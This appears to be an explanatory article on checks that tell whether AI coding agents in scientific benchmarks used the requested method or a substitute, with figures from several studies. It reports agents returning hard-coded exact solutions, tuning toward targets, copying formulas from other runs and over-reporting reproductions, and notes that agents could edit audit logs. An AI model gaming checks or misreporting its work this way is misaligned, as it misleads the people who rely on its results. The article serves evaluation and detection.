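| Label | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Methodological deviation | 111 | 26% |
| Circular reasoning, such as tuning parameters to hit the target | 42 | 10% |
| Under-training or simplification | 28 | 7% |

The label for circular reasoning applied to 19 of 85 runs by Claude Code with Kimi K2.5, but to only 4 of 85 by the agent that Huang and colleagues built for the benchmark. None of these figures is a rate of false passes, because they include runs that failed. The label for methodological deviation also covers plain mistakes, such as wrong units. The judge's labels often differed from the experts'.

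Linghu and Wang found that about one in ten passing runs in PDEViBench returned the exact solution. This rate covers only one agent and one prompt, and it leaves out milder substitutions, such as a numerical solver that departs from the prescribed scheme.

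## Which checks can tell the requested method from a substitute?

A substitute that matches the reference answer on one input often fails on another, and it usually differs from the requested method in its intermediate steps. Benchmark developers can therefore rerun the program on changed data, compare its intermediate results, or measure how its error shrinks as the grid gets finer. They can also require a record of how the agent produced each number, and test each check against known substitutes before releasing it.

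### Changing the problem

Linghu and Wang cite metamorphic testing as a precedent for rerunning agents' programs on changed data. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes the input in a way that has a predictable effect on the output. The choice of change matters because some changes leave a shortcut undetected.

For the Poisson problem with the source term f = 2π² sin(πx) sin(πy), an agent can skip the solver and return f / (2π²). Doubling f doesn't expose this shortcut, because its output doubles along with the true solution. Changing the shape of the source to f = 5π² sin(πx) sin(2πy) does expose it, because the true solution is then sin(πx) sin(2πy) and the shortcut returns 2.5 times that. A standard finite-difference solver on a 16 by 16 grid is within 1.3% of the true solution in both cases.

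### Ninety programs that were hard to read

Linghu and Wang used such reruns to check whether a passing program had solved its equation or returned the exact solution. For most programs, an automatic tracer could follow the returned array back to the computation that produced it, but it could not for 90 programs from the main experiment and six later sets of runs. Two experts in numerical methods read these 90 programs and agreed that 42 were invalid, but they disagreed about 47 of the other 48.

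Linghu and Wang then settled all 90 cases by running the programs:

1. They took the task's exact solution u and added half of a different pattern w, which gave a new solution v = u + w/2.
2. They derived the source term, boundary data and initial state that belong to v.
3. They edited only the lines of the program that define these data, and ran it.
4. They compared the output with v. The error could be up to the task's tolerance or ten times the program's original error, whichever was larger.

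With u = sin(πx) sin(πy) and w = sin(πx) sin(2πy), the standard solver's error rises from 0.37% to 0.65%, well below the 3.7% limit. The program that divides by 2π² has an error of 67%.

Of the 90 programs, 62 solved the changed problem. The other 28 had errors between 8% and 110%. Linghu and Wang then ran those 28 on data that kept one feature of the original task, and all of them were accurate again. For example, 13 computed one component of a vector field and returned half of it as the other component, which was correct for the original task. These programs solve an equation numerically, but only for problems with that feature. Linghu and Wang call them instance-specific solvers and count them as valid.

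None of the 90 programs returned a disguised exact solution, including the 42 that both experts had rejected. The experts had noticed a real flaw in 27 of those 42, which were instance-specific. A benchmark for general solvers would reject those 27 too. The other 15 solved the changed problem without special help.

The experts were careful readers who gave the same label 96% of the time on 250 other programs. The 90 programs were the hardest cases, so the experts' record on them does not show how well they judge ordinary code. In the 47 disputed programs, the formula for the exact solution appears only in the source term and the stated initial state, where a genuine solver may also use it. A judge who only reads the code can easily see the formula and conclude that the program cheated. The same problem could affect the language models that grade code for PaperBench or label "methodological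 deviation" in AutoMat. A rerun is a better basis for a verdict than a reader's suspicion that the method was substituted.

Whether instance-specific solvers count as passes affects the comparison between guides for the agent. In experiments, 80 of 128 runs passed with a guide that prescribed the numerical method in prose, and 76 of 128 passed with a minimal guide. If only programs that solve the changed problem count, 80 runs still pass with the prescriptive guide, but 54 pass with the minimal one.

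### Hidden variants of the same task

Because editing programs by hand is slow, Linghu and Wang ran another experiment in which they asked for a function that takes a description of the problem as input, so that they could rerun it without editing it. Codex, with two different models, made 64 attempts at 32 tasks that have no closed-form solution, and it saw only the basic version of each task.

Three of the hidden variants were simple. One made the source 35% stronger, another raised the boundary value from 0 to 0.125, and the third used a finer grid. The rest changed the problem's structure, for instance by moving the corner of an L-shaped domain or turning the direction of a flow. To see whether these variants could catch a cheat, Linghu and Wang also wrote programs of their own:

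| Constructed program | Basic task | Stronger source | Raised boundary | Finer grid | Structural variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General solver | All pass | All pass | All pass | All pass | All pass |
| Rescales and shifts stored solutions | All pass | All pass | All pass | All pass | None pass |
| Runs a solver but returns the target | All pass | None pass | None pass | All pass | 24 of 64 pass |
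| Returns a stored or hard-coded answer | All pass | None pass | None pass | None pass | None pass |

The structural variants are needed to catch the program that rescales stored solutions. In a linear problem with zero boundary values, a source that is 35% stronger makes the solution 35% larger, so the program can multiply the stored solution by 1.35. It can handle the raised boundary by adding a multiple of a second stored field. Linghu and Wang therefore kept a structural variant only if the best such combination of stored fields missed the reference answer by at least twice the tolerance.

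Of the agent's 64 attempts, 34 passed the basic task, and all 34 also passed every variant. This is good evidence that those programs solve more than one instance. Because the agent never cheated, the evidence for how well the variants catch cheating comes entirely from the constructed programs.

Four of the 34 should not count for much. The description of one family of tasks left out a formula that the agent needed, and the four programs that passed in that family had taken it from programs written in other runs. Rerunning a program cannot reveal this kind of copying, because it shows only what the program computes.

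Once the function has a standard form, rerunning it requires only computing time and one more reference answer per variant. The main weakness of this check is that a simplified method still passes if it agrees with the requested method on the variant. With a 5% tolerance, the small-angle pendulum formula still passes if the tester changes the amplitude from 0.5 to 0.3 radians, but it fails at 2 radians. A variant should therefore move the problem towards conditions where the simplification becomes inaccurate.

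### Comparing intermediate results

One task in Imaging-101, reconstructing a film of a black hole from sparse radio measurements, shows how a simplified method can pass a test of the final result. The reference method, StarWarps, assumes that the image changes from frame to frame by smooth motion and models that motion with a warp operator. The task description hints at this. Claude 4.6 Opus planned to treat each frame as the previous one plus random noise. The resulting images were noticeably worse than the reference but stayed within the allowed margin, so the run passed. Chen and colleagues explain that the simpler assumption does little harm because the motion in the test data is slow and smooth.

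Chen and colleagues could identify the substitution because they also evaluate plans. A language model lists the differences between the agent's plan and the reference plan. Two experts, who don't know which model wrote the agent's plan, then decide whether each part is acceptable, and both have to approve. Claude passed 17 of the 57 tasks from start to finish, but the experts had not approved its plan in four of those. Experts have to review every plan, and a program can still depart from a plan they approved.

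A check can also compare the results of individual steps in the calculation with recorded values, as Imaging-101's tests of single functions do. This can expose mistakes that checking only the output would miss. In one task on magnetic resonance imaging, the scanner has several receiver coils, and each is more sensitive to some parts of the body than to others. The program has to add up the coils' signals, weighted by their sensitivities, and divide by the square root of the summed squares of the sensitivities. All seven models left out the division.

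Suppose, for illustration, that two coils have sensitivities of 0.6 and 0.8 at one point and 0.3 and 0.4 at another. The divisor is 1 at the first point and 0.5 at the second, so skipping the division leaves the first point unchanged but makes the second half as bright as it should be. The array still has the right shape and type, and only the comparison with the recorded values, at a relative tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰, revealed the error.

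Such tests take a lot of work to prepare. Imaging-101 has 1,437 of these functions across its 57 tasks. The tests also reject some programs for harmless differences. Chen and colleagues attribute 42% of the function-level failures to a sign, scale, axis order or normalisation that differs from the reference. Some of these differences are real errors, like the missing division, but others are only different conventions. In an X-ray tomography task, an agent failed the function tests because of its projection convention and scaling, but its complete program was internally consistent and produced an acceptable image.

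The function tests also come with the reference plan, so they don't show which method an agent would choose on its own. A task can check that only if it has the agent write the whole program and save intermediate results that the requested method produces and that don't depend on a convention. The energies of individual particles, which revealed the simplified method in PRBench's nuclear physics task, are a good example.

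### Halving the grid spacing

For programs that solve an equation on a grid, the rate at which the error shrinks contains information about the scheme. If h is the spacing between grid points, the error is roughly

E(h) ≈ C · hᵖ

where C depends on the problem and p is the order of the scheme. Halving the spacing therefore divides the error by about 2ᵖ, which is 4 for a second-order scheme and 2 for a first-order one.

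| Program | Error at spacing h | Error at spacing h/2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order scheme on the sine problem | 0.37% | 0.09% | 4 |
| First-order scheme in Linghu and Wang's flow problems | 5.7% to 7.9% | 2.5% to 3.5% | About 2.3 |
| Exact formula on the sine problem | Rounding only | Rounding only | No pattern |
| Second-order scheme for the wrong equations (invented) | 9.4% | 9.1% | 1.03 |

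The programs in the second row estimate the effect of the flow from the grid point upstream. This scheme is valid, but if a task had required a second-order scheme, the ratio would have revealed the substitution, even on a grid fine enough for the programs to meet the tolerance.

In the last row, the model is wrong by 9%, as a plane strain calculation would be for a steel plate under plane stress, and the grid adds an error of 0.4%. Refining the grid removes only the grid error, so the total error hardly changes.

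This comparison needs the correct answer. Without it, the tester can only compare successive runs, which doesn't reveal that the model is wrong. Its errors on three grids would be 9.4%, 9.1% and 9.025%, so the results would change by 0.3 points and then by 0.075. The ratio of those changes is exactly 4, which is the right convergence rate even though the program is converging to the wrong answer.

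The ratio also can't distinguish two methods of the same order, such as finite differences and simple finite elements, and it can be misleading even when the method is right. At the inner corner of an L-shaped domain, the solution's derivatives can become infinite, which slows the convergence of a correct second-order scheme. A solver with a fixed internal grid gives a ratio near 1, because requesting output at more points doesn't refine its calculation. The check takes only one or two more runs, though in two dimensions each halving of the grid spacing requires about four times as many grid points.

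### Tracing each number to its source

When a method has no grid to refine and no obvious variant to run, evaluators can ask for provenance, a record of where each result came from. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) describes a workflow that requires such a record for every claim an agent tries to replicate. The agent works from the text of the paper it is replicating, without the authors' code.

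Before the agent can mark a claim as replicated, its files must connect the passages or equations in the paper that justify the method, the code that implements them, the run that produced the output, and a comparison with the published result. A recording program stores each run's command, its error messages and a hash of every output file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone edits the file. Scripts then check the records and reject any output whose hash matches that of a figure from the paper, as well as any claim that rests only on a resemblance to the published result.

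A run counts as a replication only if the agent can justify every part of its method from the paper or from an assumption it has written down. Otherwise, the agent may still report the run as a deviation.

Hans and Bilionis tested the workflow in 12 runs on four papers, and the agents completed all 158 claims they had listed. Because every claim passed, we can't tell from the experiment how often the scripts would stop a substitute. The agent also writes most of the record, including the rule for what counts as a match, which it must set before judging the output. The scripts can confirm that the record is complete and consistent, but only someone who understands both the code and the cited equation can judge whether the code implements it. Hans and Bilionis acknowledge that the hashes miss altered copies of a figure, and that passing the checks does not prove that the implementation is the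 only one consistent with the paper.

In RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues use a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, to inspect the evidence. The model traces every reported number to the command that produced it and can recompute a metric from saved outputs, but it does not repeat the experiment. It scores each run from 0 to 10, and a run needs at least 8 to count as a reproduction.

A matching number is not enough for an 8. The effect of a problem with the method depends on how serious it is:

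- If the evidence shows that a deviation does not change the measured quantity, the run can still score 8.
- If the number is within tolerance but a deviation from the protocol remains unresolved, the run scores 7, which counts as partial.
- If the agent rewrote the method and never validated it, the run scores 4.
- If the agent put a substitute quantity in place of the target or copied the number from the paper, the run scores 0.

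The scoring program enforces some of these rules itself. It sets the score to zero whenever the auditor records a serious violation, whatever score the auditor gave. It also lowers a score of 6 or more to 1 if the auditor found no evidence that the experiment ran. Of the 400 runs, 55 got a zero for a breach of integrity.

The agents' own reports would have been unreliable. They reported 128 reproductions, but the auditor confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43, and the auditor confirmed only 10 of its runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19, fewer than the 27 the auditor confirmed.

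The auditor makes mistakes too. Salunkhe and colleagues had people grade the 396 runs that started, with one grader per run. The auditor's verdicts on reproduction had an F1 score of 0.82 against those grades. The agent can also edit the logs that the auditor reads, and no integrity check would detect this. Salunkhe and colleagues tell the auditor to treat the files as unverified claims, but a careful forgery might still succeed. Storing the logs where the agent can't write to them would be a simple improvement.

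### Trying out known substitutes

Each of these checks can miss a substitute, so it makes sense to test the checks themselves. Laboratories use negative controls, samples that should give a negative result, to find out whether a test reacts to the wrong thing. For a benchmark, a negative control is a program that the check should reject.

Linghu and Wang used such controls for both kinds of rerun. In the hidden-variant rerun, the program that rescales stored solutions passed every simple variant. Testing only programs that actually solve the problem would not have revealed this weakness. To test the edited-program rerun, they used 20 programs from the main experiment that had returned the exact solution. They also wrote five that read the data and run a solver but still use the exact solution to produce the output, for example by averaging it with the solver's result. The rerun detected all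 25.

Only ten of those 25 programs ran a solver as a disguise, so the evidence about well-hidden shortcuts is limited. A check that missed a quarter of such programs would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

All these controls return a known answer. None of them solves a simplified version of the equations, which is what an agent does when it uses Hartree–Fock for helium or plane strain for a thin plate. SciCode tried GPT-4's wrong programs on its tests, but deliberately running a known simplification of the physics seems to be much rarer.

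Running a negative control would often take little work, because simplified methods are usually easy to write. For SciCode's corrected helium test, nobody needs to write a program, because the known Hartree–Fock energy already shows that Hartree–Fock could pass. If a substitute passes, the benchmark's makers could change the test and try again. Negative controls can't rule out a substitute that nobody thought of, but the simplifications in textbooks are a sensible place to start.

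### Is a different method always a failure?

Many people who ask an agent for a temperature or a binding energy don't care how it gets the number, as long as it's right. A check that requires one method may reject an answer that is just as good or better. In one of Linghu and Wang's experiments, some agents had a guide that prescribed the numerical scheme, while others had one that let them choose. The agents that chose wrote programs with errors about 15 times smaller on average, but the programs took 9.3 seconds longer to run and slightly fewer passed (77 of 128 compared with 80).

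Checking the method can be unfair when the task doesn't specify one. If a prompt asks only for the period of a pendulum swinging with an amplitude of 0.5 radians, to within 5%, the small-angle formula is a correct solution, and an evaluator who fails it is enforcing a rule that the agent never saw.

When a task specifies a method, there is usually a reason. A research group may need results comparable with its earlier calculations, which all used the same density functional. A physicist may ask for DMRG on a short chain as practice for a long one, where exact diagonalisation would run out of memory. A more accurate answer from another method doesn't help either of them, and it could mislead them if the agent doesn't mention the change.

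Benchmarks differ in which substitutes they accept. AutoMat gives its top score only to runs that use the exact method. Imaging-101's experts approve a plan if it is a reasonable alternative that could produce a correct image. RECLAIM accepts any faithful route to the result. PDEViBench accepts any genuine numerical solver, although its guide prescribes finite differences. Linghu and Wang recommend reporting the route-valid score next to the plain pass rate, which lets readers who care only about the output use the latter.

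The black hole task falls between the two cases, because its description only hints at the warp operator. Chen and colleagues note that a simple working prototype is often a legitimate starting point in scientific imaging, and when the motion is slow, the agent's version may be all an astronomer needs. If the benchmark is meant to test whether an agent can implement StarWarps, the prompt should require it, and the test data should include motion fast enough to make the simpler method fail.
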